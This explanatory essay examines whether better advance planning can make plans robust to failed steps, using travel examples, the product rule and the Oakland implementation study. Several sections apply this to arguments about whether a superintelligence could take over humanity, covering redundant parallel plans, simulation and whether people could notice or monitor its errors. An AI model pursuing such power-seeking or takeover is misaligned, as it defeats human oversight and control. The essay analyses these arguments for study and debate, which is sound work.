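# Whether Better Planning Can Produce Plans That Survive Failures in Execution

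## What it means for a plan to survive failed steps

A plan is a set of actions, chosen in advance, that should together achieve a goal. When someone carries it out, a step can fail, and later steps may have depended on its result. Researchers in operations research (the mathematics of running organisations), safety engineering, and the branch of computer science that writes planning programs for robots and spacecraft have long studied how a plan can still reach its goal when this happens. The question has recently entered the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, because some arguments about what a very capable AI could do depend on how good a plan can get before anyone starts on it.

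An ordinary journey illustrates most of the problem. Suppose a traveller has to be in another city by evening, and must catch a bus to the station, a train to the airport and then a noon flight. If she misses one leg, she can't use the next. She can prepare for a missed connection in four ways.

### Preparing for the journey

The simplest way for the traveller to prepare is to choose a fixed itinerary, such as the 8:10 bus, the 8:50 train and the noon flight. If she follows it whatever happens, she is carrying out a *fixed plan*, a sequence of actions she chose in advance and performs regardless of what she observes on the way. Engineers call this "open-loop". A lawn sprinkler on a timer works the same way, so it waters the grass even when it is raining.

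The traveller can also write alternatives into her itinerary, such as calling a taxi if the bus has not come by 8:20, or taking the airport coach if the departure board shows no train. This makes it a *contingent plan*, which gives an action for each observation she foresaw. Computer scientists draw such a plan as a tree. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014), the nodes are actions and the branches are observations, and the tree counts as a solution if it leads to the goal from every starting situation the planner considers possible. If each of the traveller's three legs can turn out in four ways that need different responses, a complete itinerary has to cover 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 courses of events. For problems of practical interest, complete trees can be "prohibitively large". The traveller also still has to make observations on the day, because she can't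 use the instruction about the taxi if she doesn't know that it is 8:20.

The traveller can also leave home two hours early. Spare time, money or other resources held back for problems not yet identified are called *slack*. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Time Reliability* gives the example of a drive that takes 20 minutes on average. A driver who adds a cushion of 40 percent, or 8 minutes, and so allows 28 minutes, arrives on time 95 percent of the time. The great attraction of slack is that the driver need not know whether roadworks or an accident will cause the delay. But slack works in two ways that are easy to confuse. Spare hours absorb the delay from a late bus without any new decision, but if a train never comes, they help only if the traveller uses them to find another way to the airport.

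If she does that, she is deciding on the way. *Adaptive execution* means choosing or revising actions during the work in light of what one has observed, including events that no plan foresaw. *The Fastest Path through a Network with Random Time-Dependent Travel Times* provides a mathematical case for it, using trips through rail, air or bus networks where travel times vary at random and also depend on the hour. Standard shortest-path algorithms do not find the route with the least expected travel time in these networks. The best onward route from a station depends on when the traveller reaches it, which she cannot know at home, so she does better to make the final choice there. The optimal solution is therefore a rule for choosing the onward route based on arrival time, rather than a single fixed path.

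The paper calls that rule adaptive, but in the terms used here it is still a contingent plan, though a very good one. Someone who knows the timetable and the odds of each delay can work out the whole rule before leaving home: take the train if she reaches the station before 8:45, and otherwise take the coach. She cannot include a response to something that never occurred to her.

### What can go wrong on the way

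An *execution failure* is a step that does not produce the result the plan depends on. It can happen in four ways, and the traveller's preparations work better against some than others.

She may know which platform she wants and still walk to the wrong one, which is a slip in a known action. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, gives a more serious example in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, in which a physician writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. Reason holds that errors are not random, and that slips occur in routine tasks in familiar surroundings. If so, a planner can prepare for them quite well. A reminder in the itinerary to check the platform number will catch some slips, and ten spare minutes let her walk back after the others, as long as she notices. Even the fixed itinerary helps a little, since a short list of familiar steps gives her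 fewer chances to mix them up.

A wrong belief about the world is harder to deal with. Suppose the 8:50 train stopped running last month, and the traveller follows her plan and finds an empty platform. Reason would call this a mistake and attribute it to planning, because she acted as she intended but the plan was inadequate. But the mistake comes to light only when somebody acts on the plan, and to the traveller it is one more step that failed. Leaving early only makes her wait longer. Alternatives help if she had doubts about the 8:50 when she wrote them down.

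When a planner knows which facts she is missing, she can sometimes solve the problem by including an observation in the plan. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) repeats an example from Tu and colleagues, in which a security robot must make sure that a window is locked. The robot has been told that the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases. A robot that checks first, and flips the lock only if the window is unlocked, always succeeds. The traveller had no doubts about the 8:50, so she didn't include a check in her itinerary. Only adaptive execution can help when a plan rests on a false belief that the planner never questioned.

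A step can also fail by chance, as when a tree falls on a railway line. Reason's 1990 definition of error, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, excludes failures caused by "some chance agency". Advance planning works best against such failures, provided the odds are known. The highway agency's eight minutes allow only for chance delays. A traveller with a long record of past delays can decide how early to leave, which alternatives to include in the itinerary and which are too unlikely to be needed. With enough slack, even a fixed itinerary may work very well.

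The last source of failure is an opponent who reacts. Suppose that a rival wants the traveller to miss her meeting, learns that she would fall back on the three o'clock flight, and buys its last seats. Unlike a storm, a rival who knows her plan can target its weakest point, so she can infer little about today's delays from past ones. Her list of alternatives also loses much of its value once the rival knows it. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, use chess to show what a planner can do instead. A player can forecast her opponent's moves only so far ahead, so in the opening she takes control of the centre, where she will have good moves whatever happens, rather than trying to work out the checkmate. Commanders in war, they argue, likewise need slack to respond to unexpected defeats and exploit unexpected successes. Against an opponent, slack and adaptive execution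 are therefore most valuable together.

Real work mixes these causes. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that repair equipment at an uncrewed lunar base, where every cause except an opponent is present. In one mission, a power unit shuts off again after the robot resets it, because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare that turns out to be unusable, so the plan rests on a wrong belief. Grasps also sometimes fail, which is a kind of slip, and equipment can change state by chance, without the robot touching it.

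Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every combination of such troubles in procedures written before launch. They compared these procedures with a system that makes new plans as it goes. In 21 test runs with contingencies or successive faults, the replanning system completed 20 and the original procedures completed none. The procedures' failure is not very surprising, since flight procedures of this type stop and wait for Earth whenever a fault falls outside their scope. The replanning system's success is more informative because its model of its tasks was unchanged, so nobody had to write the particular repairs into it beforehand.

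### Three meanings of "robust"

People who think that a plan will come through such failures usually call it robust. They may have any of three things in mind.

One meaning of surviving failed steps is that the plan works in every foreseen case. Computer science has an exact version of this, called conformant planning. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes a planner that starts with a set of possible initial situations and a set of possible results for each action. It then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal whichever of these possibilities turn out to be real. Contingent planning adds observations to the same model. Neither uses probabilities, so a plan must work in every case in the set, however unlikely, but need not work in any case outside it.

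Another meaning is that the plan works with high probability. The driver who allows 28 minutes has a robust plan in this sense, even though it fails about one time in twenty and some of those failures are foreseeable.

Or the word can mean that the plan leaves good options after a surprise. The University of Cambridge's *Robustness Analysis* describes a planning method that turns this into a number, citing a chapter in a 1989 book that Jonathan Rosenhead edited:

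robustness of a first decision = acceptable final options still open after it ÷ all acceptable final options

If four flights would get the traveller to her meeting in time, a ticket valid only for the noon flight scores 1/4, and a ticket valid on all four scores 1. The measure is crude because it counts the four flights separately even if the same fog would ground them all, but it captures fallback options, which the other two meanings can miss. Levinstein and Rushing make the same point with two people who set off for an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi. There is no difference between them while the bus runs, but if it breaks down, only the one with taxi money can still get there.

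Specialists disagree about which of these to call robustness. David Woods, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, describes it in an Increment interview, *Dr. David D. Woods*, as the ability to withstand known risks. He uses a separate term, "graceful extensibility", for coping with surprise. Woods (2018), *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines this as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge its boundaries. The opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance once events push the system past those boundaries. Surprise in this sense is a fault in the planner's model, and Woods says it is "not simply a matter of expected frequency or probability". If a traveller put the odds of a rail strike at 3 percent and the strike comes, she has had bad luck, but her model was not at fault. Levinstein and Rushing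 therefore use "robust" for very nearly the quality that Woods calls graceful extensibility and distinguishes from robustness.

The choice of meaning matters because different meanings can favour different plans. The traveller might, for example, list ten kinds of trouble and compare two itineraries. Itinerary A can handle all ten, but its connections are tight, and on 3 days in 100 something not on the list makes her miss the flight. Itinerary B has her leave very early, and the spare hours cover everything except a rail strike, which is on the list and happens on 1 day in 100. A is better if surviving means working in every foreseen case, but B is more likely to get her there, on 99 days in 100 rather than 97. Neither figure measures what she could still do on the day she misses the flight.

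The same thing happens in public planning. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) examined measures that planners use when they cannot agree on how likely various futures are. Some measures rank options by their worst case, others by their regret, and others by the number of futures in which the result is good enough. The paper's cases were water supply in Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine. Different measures can rank the same options differently, which the paper attributes to different aims for robustness, such as avoiding very bad outcomes or keeping regret low.

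Many disputes about plans arise because people switch between these meanings. Having an answer to every failure the planner can foresee makes a plan almost certain to work only if the foreseen cases make up nearly all of what might happen and the answers themselves work. Concluding that the plan will also cope with surprises requires assuming that someone will be there who can notice them and has the means to respond. Critics can make a similar mistake when they point to an event no planner would have thought of and conclude that the plan will probably fail. The plan's coverage is incomplete, but such events may be rare, or a few spare hours may be enough to recover from them.

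### Why the question arises for AI

Planning and acting are separate abilities. Nau's lecture slides for an AI textbook, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025), describe planning as deciding what actions to perform and acting as deciding how to perform them, and warn that an agent can't plan everything in advance. An AI might therefore plan far better than people and still carry out long tasks unreliably. In November 2026, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Whether such unreliability would matter much is disputed in arguments about *takeover*, in which an AI or group of AIs gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. These arguments often concern a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual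 work, including planning. Weak execution would hardly hold back such an AI if it could decide in advance how to handle failed steps, but it might hold it back a great deal if most failures have to be noticed and solved as they happen. Levinstein and Rushing list, among the premises of the usual case for existential risk from AI, that AIs smarter than humans would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals. By contrast, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the uncertainty that makes intelligence necessary also limits how much it can achieve.

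## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

People who think a superintelligence could succeed despite weak execution imagine a simple plan in which few things must go right. They also expect it to have plenty of *redundancy*, meaning more ways to reach a result than it needs, so that one failure does not end the plan. Their critics think that anyone who does something new has to learn by failing at it, and that foresight can't replace this. Much of the argument has taken place in blog posts and forum comments, where people seldom state all their assumptions.

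### The case for simple, redundant plans

Very capable people already prefer simple projects in fields where mistakes have severe consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades and thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, describes this preference among engineers in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He argues that engineers whose projects allow no second try, such as space probes, succeed because they attempt only things that are "so incredibly straightforward as to be actually possible".

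He imagines someone asking an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that safely stops people from ageing. The engineer refuses, because science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like. A space probe, by contrast, starts from an idea that known science strongly implies would work if nothing surprising happened. Even with such a straightforward idea, building a working probe takes enormous care, and some probes fail anyway.

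The remark is about people who hope to build a safe superintelligence, a project Yudkowsky thinks a wise engineer would not attempt. Applying it to an AI's own plans also requires assuming that the AI shares the engineers' discipline and that there is a straightforward way to get what it wants. The first assumption is fairly plausible, because a planner that overrates complicated plans isn't a very good planner. But skill in planning doesn't guarantee that a simple project exists. Yudkowsky's aerospace engineer, for example, is very competent and still tells the client that the job can't be done.

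In one of his novels, he gave the idea a numerical limit. A nobleman teaches his son the "Rule of Three", which says that a plot will never work in real life if it needs more than three different things to happen. The nobleman adds that only a fool would attempt a plot as complicated as the rule allows, so the real limit is two. The son remembers this when a friend tells him about a scheme to convince each of two rival leaders that the boys are secretly working for him, so that each will help them in ways the other won't notice. The son thinks the scheme is hopeless, and just what someone would come up with if they had learned plotting from plays.

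A rule from a novel is not evidence about what works. The nobleman in the novel partly concedes this when he explains that plays about brilliant schemers are always unrealistic, because a playwright who knew what such people would really do would be taking over the world instead of writing plays. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital on the difficulty of writing characters smarter than oneself, cites Yudkowsky's advice to authors on a related problem. An author can declare a good-sounding idea a success, whereas many such ideas fail in real life.

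Still, the rule is useful for stating the claim, because applying it requires counting the things that must happen. It doesn't specify how likely each of them has to be, although a plan that depends on two near-certainties is much better than one that depends on two long shots. It also leaves out backups and anything the plotter might do once the plot starts to go wrong.

In a forum discussion about whether a superintelligence would make mistakes, one participant suggested that an AI might be able to threaten humanity by solving only fairly manageable problems. The participant supposed that a human could reliably solve them given a thousand years to think and then a hundred simultaneous first tries at different plans, which back each other up because only one has to succeed. If even one such opportunity exists, the participant would expect a superintelligence to work out the plans in minutes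 or hours.

This is the closest that any of these writers comes to the full claim. The thousand years stand for better planning and the hundred tries for redundancy. Because the tries are simultaneous, none can benefit from another's failure, so the claim does not depend on the AI learning between tries. If the tries fail for unrelated reasons, a hundred plans that each have a 3 percent chance of working give about a 95 percent chance that at least one works. But if all hundred rely on the same belief about the world, and they all work if it is true and all fail if it is false, the chance is still only 3 percent. A thousand years of thought might well expose such a belief, but it might also produce a hundred ingenious plans that share it.

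The participant offered this as a possibility and asked how critics could be confident that no such opportunity exists. That is a fair question, because the AI needs only one route to takeover, so a critic who wants to rule out takeover has to rule out every route. But anyone who thinks takeover is likely still has to give reasons to believe that a route exists.

### The case for learning on the way

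The participant was answering an essay whose author expects a superintelligence to go on making mistakes however clever it becomes. The author relies on a distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A person can learn every fact in a cycling manual and still fall off the bicycle. In the author's view, know-how is what people care about when they talk about intelligence, and it comes from trying and failing. Even theoretical knowledge comes mostly from people "trying stuff and writing down what happened". So if an AI attempts something radically new, there are no earlier attempts for it to learn from.

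The participant asked whether knowing more facts at least reduces the number of failures it takes to learn a skill, since schools and books would otherwise be worthless. The author agreed that it does. This is a large concession, because the dispute is now about how much experience foresight can replace, rather than whether it can replace any. The participant then suggested that existing records contain a great deal of know-how that nobody has extracted, enough that they could nearly settle how to do some things humans have never done. The author thinks that a new enough task requires know-how those records don't contain. Neither proposed a way to measure this.

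The answer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A traveller who has never used a particular airport can work out a lot about it from descriptions of other airports, and a cleverer traveller could work out more. But neither could learn from a description written last year that a lift broke down there this morning. Some of what the critics call learning by failure is general skill, which an AI might extract from old records, but the rest is knowledge of present facts, which someone has to observe.

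Another participant expected mistakes almost to disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because such an AI would use observations to build simulations. If a simulation contains a million identical parts, the same few parameters describe them all, so the AI needs far less data to estimate them than if each part had its own. It could then use a simulation of atoms to build one of molecules that takes less computation, and continue through cells and people to the whole world. The participant recognised that this works only if the real world has the same structure as the simulation. That is a strong requirement, because a planner with a false belief it has never questioned will build the belief into its simulation, and running the simulation more often won't reveal the error.

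Some uncertainty would remain even if the simulation had the right structure. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow into large differences later. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that eliminating the uncertainty would require perfectly precise measurements, which do not seem possible. Once atomic-scale uncertainty has grown large enough, no intelligence can predict how the system will move.

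The AI's plan could still succeed in an unpredictable world. A commenter on a different essay pointed out that you don't need to forecast the weather a week ahead if your plan will work in any weather. Critics therefore have to show both that success depends on something unpredictable and that no single course of action would do well however that thing turned out.

### What follows if the AI makes mistakes

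Several readers took the essay on mistakes to be reassuring, and some objected to it for that reason. One pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and asked whether errors at that level do much to reduce humans' advantage over chimpanzees in a conflict. The author replied that the essay was meant to make superintelligence look more dangerous, since such an AI could dominate people whenever it wanted to and might also kill them by accident while trying out physics it hadn't mastered. The author allowed that it might bungle a deliberate attack and leave people alive, but said this would reduce the risk only slightly, because defeating humans would not stay at the edge of its abilities for long. The participant who had asked about schools and books apologised for misreading the essay and largely agreed with it.

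The author who argues most directly that know-how requires failure does not think this would protect anyone for long. The author expects mistakes to cluster around tasks the AI is only just able to attempt, and to be few on tasks well within its abilities. The author and the defenders of simple plans therefore disagree less about takeover than about what else a superintelligence might get wrong.

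*The bullseye framework* uses fallibility to argue the opposite, that most human-level or better AIs will be "fallible and beatable" and unable to take over the world. An AI is fallible if some of its steps fail, and beatable if people can take advantage of those failures before it recovers. According to the essay on mistakes, a superintelligence would be fallible, but people probably wouldn't even recognise its errors. Evidence that AIs make mistakes therefore doesn't establish whether those mistakes would stop them.

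Wiles's case illustrates what the missing evidence would have to cover. He repaired the proof about a year after the error came to light, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. He could do so because the mistake had destroyed nothing he needed and nobody was trying to stop him. A planner who makes a mistake against an opponent might lose both advantages, or the mistake might not matter at all if the opponent is slow to notice.

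People also disagree about whether takeover arguments require a plan that needs no correction. In another forum exchange, a critic argued that any takeover plan would contain steps that an AI could not compute in advance. The AI would need many experiments, which would take time, expose it to bad luck and give people a chance to notice. A defender answered that hardly anyone bases their fears on an AI that gets everything right without experiments or changes of course. The defender also thought that a few extra months might be of little use if nobody can monitor the AI well. The critic replied that anyone who expects humanity to die shortly after a powerful enough AI appears is assuming a plan that needs no correction, and the two did not settle the matter.

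The claim has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that better planning can make correction unnecessary, and it is refuted if the AI has to check the situation before acting at even one point. The weak version is that better planning can make corrections few and easy. This is much more plausible, but it means the plan still depends on how well the AI notices problems and responds to them. Someone who holds only the weak version can't dismiss evidence that AIs are unreliable at long tasks by answering that a superintelligence would have thought of everything.

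### Planning in order to adapt

Simple plans and adaptive execution seem less opposed once planning includes preparing to change course. Levinstein and Rushing define one kind of power as the ability to make plans that withstand changes in the world, so one agent is more powerful than another to the degree that its plans withstand them better. They distinguish this from control over resources that matter to humanity, such as money, materials and other people's decisions. They also distinguish it from being well placed to achieve many different goals, since an agent can be well placed to get the one thing it wants but poorly placed to get anything else.

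They understand planning as what the psychologist William James called "fixed end, varying means", in which the agent keeps its goal but changes how it pursues it. Often the agent can only improve its position, as their chess player does when she takes the centre before she can see how she will win. This is unnecessary for other goals, such as making a sandwich, because a person with the ingredients at home can foresee every step.

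The airport example shows that the planner and whoever carries out the plan have different jobs. A traveller might decide to try the train first because she could still take a taxi afterwards, whereas setting off by taxi or bus would rule out the train. She can decide this at home, without knowing whether anything will go wrong. Defenders of simple plans are right that she can prepare for trouble she has not identified, but as critics point out, this helps little if she fails to notice the trouble.

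Levinstein and Rushing list four abilities that an AI would need to seek this kind of power. It must distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, and judge the strengths and weaknesses of its plans. It must also reason backwards from its goal to the conditions that would achieve it, and break those conditions down into further ones. The last ability would help it find weak points in its backups. For example, a taxi to the airport is a weak backup for a bus because both depend on traffic, while a train may depend on the state of the track instead.

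An AI could exercise all four abilities before taking any action, and the list doesn't include noticing during the work that a step has failed. Levinstein and Rushing introduce adaptation earlier, in their account of having goals, which includes adjusting one's means to one's current situation. This is reasonable for asking what a goal-directed agent would want, but it can't show that any particular AI, however good at planning, will adapt well in practice. They do point out that an option's value depends on the abilities of whoever holds it. For example, a car is a much better way of getting to work on time for someone who can drive.

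Levinstein and Rushing also do not think that a capable agent will always choose the most robust plan. It may prefer a fragile plan that offers a small chance of extreme success. A robust plan also need not involve taking over anything. They put the probability that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 percent, mainly because they are so unsure what its goals would be and what would best serve those goals.

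### Five claims to check separately

An argument that a superintelligence's plan would survive failed steps may depend on any of five claims. Evidence for one does little to support the others.

1. A short route to the goal exists. Only a few things have to go right, including the things that the plan takes for granted. Better planning makes an AI more likely to find such a route if there is one, but whether there is one depends on the world. Someone who makes this claim should be able to say, at least in outline, what would have to happen and how likely each part is.

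2. The backups fail independently. No single fault, false belief or move by an opponent disables several of them at once. To check this, one has to ask what the backups have in common, since the number of them reveals very little.

3. The remaining uncertainty can be handled without observation. The AI does not have to predict everything, provided that the same actions succeed however the unknown facts turn out. The claim is false of any plan in which two possible situations call for different actions and the AI can't tell beforehand which one it will face. If it is true of a whole plan, that plan can work without the abilities described in the next two claims.

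4. The plan can be repaired. After a failure, enough time and resources remain for another attempt, and the failure has not put the goal out of reach. This depends on the situation as well as on the planner, because even a brilliant planner can't use an opportunity that has gone. People face the same problem in making AI safe, and Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* examines whether they must succeed at the first attempt that matters.

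5. The planner can adapt while acting. It notices that something has gone wrong, works out what, chooses a better action and carries that out too. Skill at writing plans is only indirect evidence of this, and records of what an AI does during long tasks are better evidence.

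## Counting the steps that must all succeed

Every step that has to succeed is another chance for a plan to fail, which is a reason to prefer simple plans. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success shows how strong that reason is, but the method is easy to misuse. Two political scientists once used it to argue that government programmes should hardly ever work, and a respected forecaster used it to give Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican candidate in 2016.

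### The product rule

Suppose the traveller on her way to the airport catches her bus on 90 days out of 100, and on 81 of those 90 days she catches her train as well. She then catches both on 81 days in 100. This is the product of 0.9, her chance of catching the bus, and 81/90, her chance of catching the train on a day when she has caught the bus. The second number is a conditional probability, which mathematicians define as just this kind of fraction:

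P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). To include a third step, one treats "A and B" as a single event and applies the rule again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The same multiplication works for any number of steps, whether or not they are independent. Since no factor can be larger than 1, adding a requirement never raises a plan's chance of success, and a plan is never more likely to succeed than its least likely step.

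Independence is a further assumption. Two steps are independent if the success of one doesn't change the odds of the other, so that P(B given A) is P(B). If a plan has n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. Assuming independence is convenient because the traveller can look up how often the train is on time, but is unlikely to find how often it is on time when her bus was. The assumption is often false, though. Snow delays both buses and trains, so the train is more likely to be on time if the bus was.

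The independence assumption matters a great deal in long plans. Suppose a plan has 70 steps, each of which succeeds on 90 days in 100. If all the steps fail on the same ten days, the plan works 90 percent of the time. If the failures are spread out so that at least one step fails every day, the plan never works. If the failures are independent, it works about 0.06 percent of the time. The reliability of each step on its own is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the plan.

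### Seventy clearances in Oakland

The number 70 comes from a real federal programme in Oakland, California. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, the political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) tried to explain why the programme had stalled. The US Economic Development Administration wanted to create permanent jobs for minorities in the city. In O'Toole's (2011) retelling, *The EDA in Oakland*, the plan was to build a hangar and a terminal and lease the terminal to a private company, which would expand and hire minority workers. The agency had the money, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

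Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of agreements the project needed. They counted 30 decision points, where participants had to agree before the work could go on. Often several participants had to consent at the same point, so the project needed 70 separate clearances. If the clearances are independent and each has a 99 percent chance, the project has about a 49 percent chance of getting all 70. At 90 percent each, the chance of getting every clearance so far falls below half by the seventh, and the chance of getting all 70 is the 0.06 percent above, or about 1 in 1,600. Hayes (2001), in *Can Implementation Work?*, quotes their conclusion that the "cards in this world are stacked against things happening".

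But plenty of federal programmes do work. Hayes's own list of sound, well-executed policies includes the moon landings, which presumably took far more than 70 agreements. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, calls this mismatch between the calculated odds and the record the Pressman–Wildavsky paradox. Under the multiplication, a programme with 70 clearances has a 90 percent chance of success only if participants refuse about one request in 665. Refusals are unlikely to be that rare, so something is probably wrong with the multiplication.

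As Alexander recounts, Elinor Bowen dropped the assumption that clearances are independent in her 1982 work and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. She also pointed to four tactics that people who run programmes use: persisting after a refusal, putting several clearances into one package, starting a bandwagon so that early agreement brings in the doubters, and cutting back the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. The figures below, which are not Bowen's, show roughly what each tactic could do for a project with 70 clearances, each with a 90 percent chance of approval, under assumptions chosen for illustration.

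| Tactic | Assumption | Chance of getting every clearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | One try for each clearance | 0.06% |
| Cutting back the policy | 35 clearances instead of 70 | 2.5% |
| Bandwagon | After the first 10 clearances, the other 60 have a 99% chance each | 19% |
| Packaging | 10 packages of 7 clearances, each package with a 90% chance | 35% |
| Persistence | Up to three independent tries for each clearance | 93% |

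Halving the policy helps surprisingly little, even though it means giving up part of the project's goal. Packaging looks much better in the table, but that figure holds only if seven people will accept a package as readily as one person accepts a single request. That may happen if everyone in the package gets something they want. If all seven judge their own item separately, the package has a 48 percent chance of being accepted, and the project's chance of success falls back to 0.06 percent.

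The bandwagon shows most clearly how conditional probabilities differ from plain ones. A participant who would have hesitated to sign first may be happy to sign eleventh. Multiplying together each participant's initial probability of signing would miss this. The effect can also go the other way, because one of the last participants to agree knows how much the others now need the signature and may ask for more.

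Alexander's objections are more basic than Bowen's. He concluded that the "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. The dependence on assumptions alone is a serious problem. Lowering the chance of each clearance from 99 to 90 percent makes success nearly 800 times less likely, and nobody had measured which figure was closer for Oakland's officials.

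The number of clearances alone therefore can't show that a project was hopeless. This doesn't make Bowen's optimism correct, since she had no better measurements to work from, and the 93 percent in the table is as hypothetical as the 0.06 percent. Alexander also suggests that successful programmes may need organisations that depend on one another, which is nearly the opposite of 70 people deciding separately.

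O'Toole objects instead that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. Anyone who looks back at a stalled project can find a long list of approvals it was waiting for. To learn whether the length of the list was to blame, one would have to count the approvals behind successful projects too. Later research has at least moved towards measurement. Hupe (2011) reports in *The thesis of incongruent implementation* that scholars in several fields have begun to study the variables that come between a government's intentions and its performance.

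### What another try is worth

Persistence does so well in the table because it makes every step more likely to succeed. If a request succeeds 90 percent of the time, three independent requests all fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Each clearance then succeeds with probability 0.999, and all 70 succeed with probability 0.999⁷⁰, or about 93 percent. Even a single retry raises each clearance's chance of success to 99 percent and the project's to about 49 percent.

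This takes little extra work. On average, 7 of the 70 first requests fail, and so does about one of the 7 second requests, so the whole project needs about 78 requests instead of 70. But whoever makes the requests has to know which ones failed. Otherwise, they would have to make all 210 requests to get the same protection, which amounts to running backups side by side.

The 93 percent figure depends first on somebody noticing each failure. If the person in charge overlooks one failure in ten, perhaps because an official said yes and then did nothing, the chance of getting through all 70 clearances drops from 93 to about 44 percent. This drop doesn't come from any flaw in the plan. Pressman and Wildavsky's account gives some reason to worry about missed failures, because agreements in Oakland had to hold after people made them, and a lapsed agreement is easier to miss than a refusal.

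A failed try must also do no lasting harm. If one failure in ten ruins the project, the result is again about 44 percent, because a failure that nobody can repair has the same effect here as one that nobody sees. Asking an official for a signature again is usually harmless. If a space probe explodes, however, trying again requires another probe. Against an opponent, a failed first try may also warn them.

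The calculation also assumes that each new try has a fresh chance of success, which is probably its most generous assumption. An official who refused because she was busy may well agree next week, but one who thinks the project is illegal will refuse all three times. If just 1 clearance in 100 meets the second kind of refusal, repeated asking cannot raise the whole project's chance of success above 49 percent. If 5 in 100 do, the limit is below 3 percent. In those cases, the person in charge has to find out why the official refused and do something else, such as change the proposal or get the consent of someone more senior.

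A planner can write "if they refuse, ask again" into a contingent plan before the work starts. The AI must still notice the refusal and act on it, so a retry is a small piece of adaptive execution. Anyone who defends a long plan by saying that the AI will try again has therefore moved from the strong version of the claim to the weak one. They also need evidence that the AI can tell a temporary obstacle from a permanent one.

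Retries also take time, which the product rule doesn't account for. Seventy consecutive clearances of a month each take almost six years even if nobody refuses. In the passage that Hayes quotes, Pressman and Wildavsky say that new programmes will at best take considerable time to get started. That is a more modest conclusion than that they will fail, and it seems better supported. A project that has barely progressed after several years may have met a final refusal, or it may just be waiting for its next signature.

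### Short plans can have hard steps

In outline, the Oakland project had three steps, the most that the "Rule of Three" from Yudkowsky's novel allows. The agency would get the buildings built, a company would lease the terminal, and the company would hire the workers. Those steps contained the 70 clearances. If the clearances divide evenly among the steps and each has a 99 percent chance of success, each step has a 79 percent chance. At 90 percent per clearance, each step has a chance of about 9 percent, though the outline looks just as simple.

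The clearances don't cover everything either. Even if everyone had consented, the company might still have found that it didn't need more workers. Hayes describes a policy as a hypothetical experiment that depends on a causal model, and adds that the model is often only a hunch. The count has to include such beliefs, because if they are false, the plan fails even when everyone has done their part.

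A three-step plan needs about a 96.6 percent chance of success at each step to have a 90 percent chance overall. With 90 percent at each step, it succeeds 73 percent of the time. A plan with thirty independent steps at 99 percent each does slightly better, at 74 percent. A shorter plan is therefore better only if its steps are not much harder, and people who shorten plans often make the steps harder.

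Shortening a plan does sometimes remove a way to fail. If the traveller finds a direct coach to the airport, she no longer has a connection to miss. She could also reduce the journey to a single step by borrowing a car and driving through a city she doesn't know at rush hour, but that might well be worse than taking the bus and the train. The virus against ageing that Yudkowsky's imagined aerospace engineer refuses to build would also make a short plan, since one would only have to make it and let it spread, but making it would be nearly all the difficulty.

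When someone argues for a simple plan in outline, a hard step is easy to overlook because it takes up one line, like an easy one. Asking for the probability of each step helps a little, but asking whether anyone has done the step before and how often it worked helps more. The engineers whom Yudkowsky praises for attempting only straightforward things can usually answer those questions for most parts of even a new space probe.

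Long plans made of small steps also offer more places to catch a failure. Ten steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time have the same overall chance of success as one large step at 90.4 percent, if each step gets only one try. If each step can be retried once, the ten small steps fail about once in 1,000 attempts and the large step about nine times in 1,000. Retrying a small step also repeats much less work. A planner who expects to notice and correct mistakes may therefore prefer the longer plan, but has good reason to look for a short one if there will be no chance to correct anything.

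### Guessing the odds of a long chain

Since measurements are usually missing, people who apply the product rule to new events mostly multiply guesses. Yudkowsky thinks they shouldn't. In a 2016 Facebook post, he used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an outcome into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a very small number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 article on Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages, which ran from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each stage, and so at most about a 2 percent chance of passing all six.

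By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the remaining two, but betting markets put the chance at about 75 percent. Trump went on to win.

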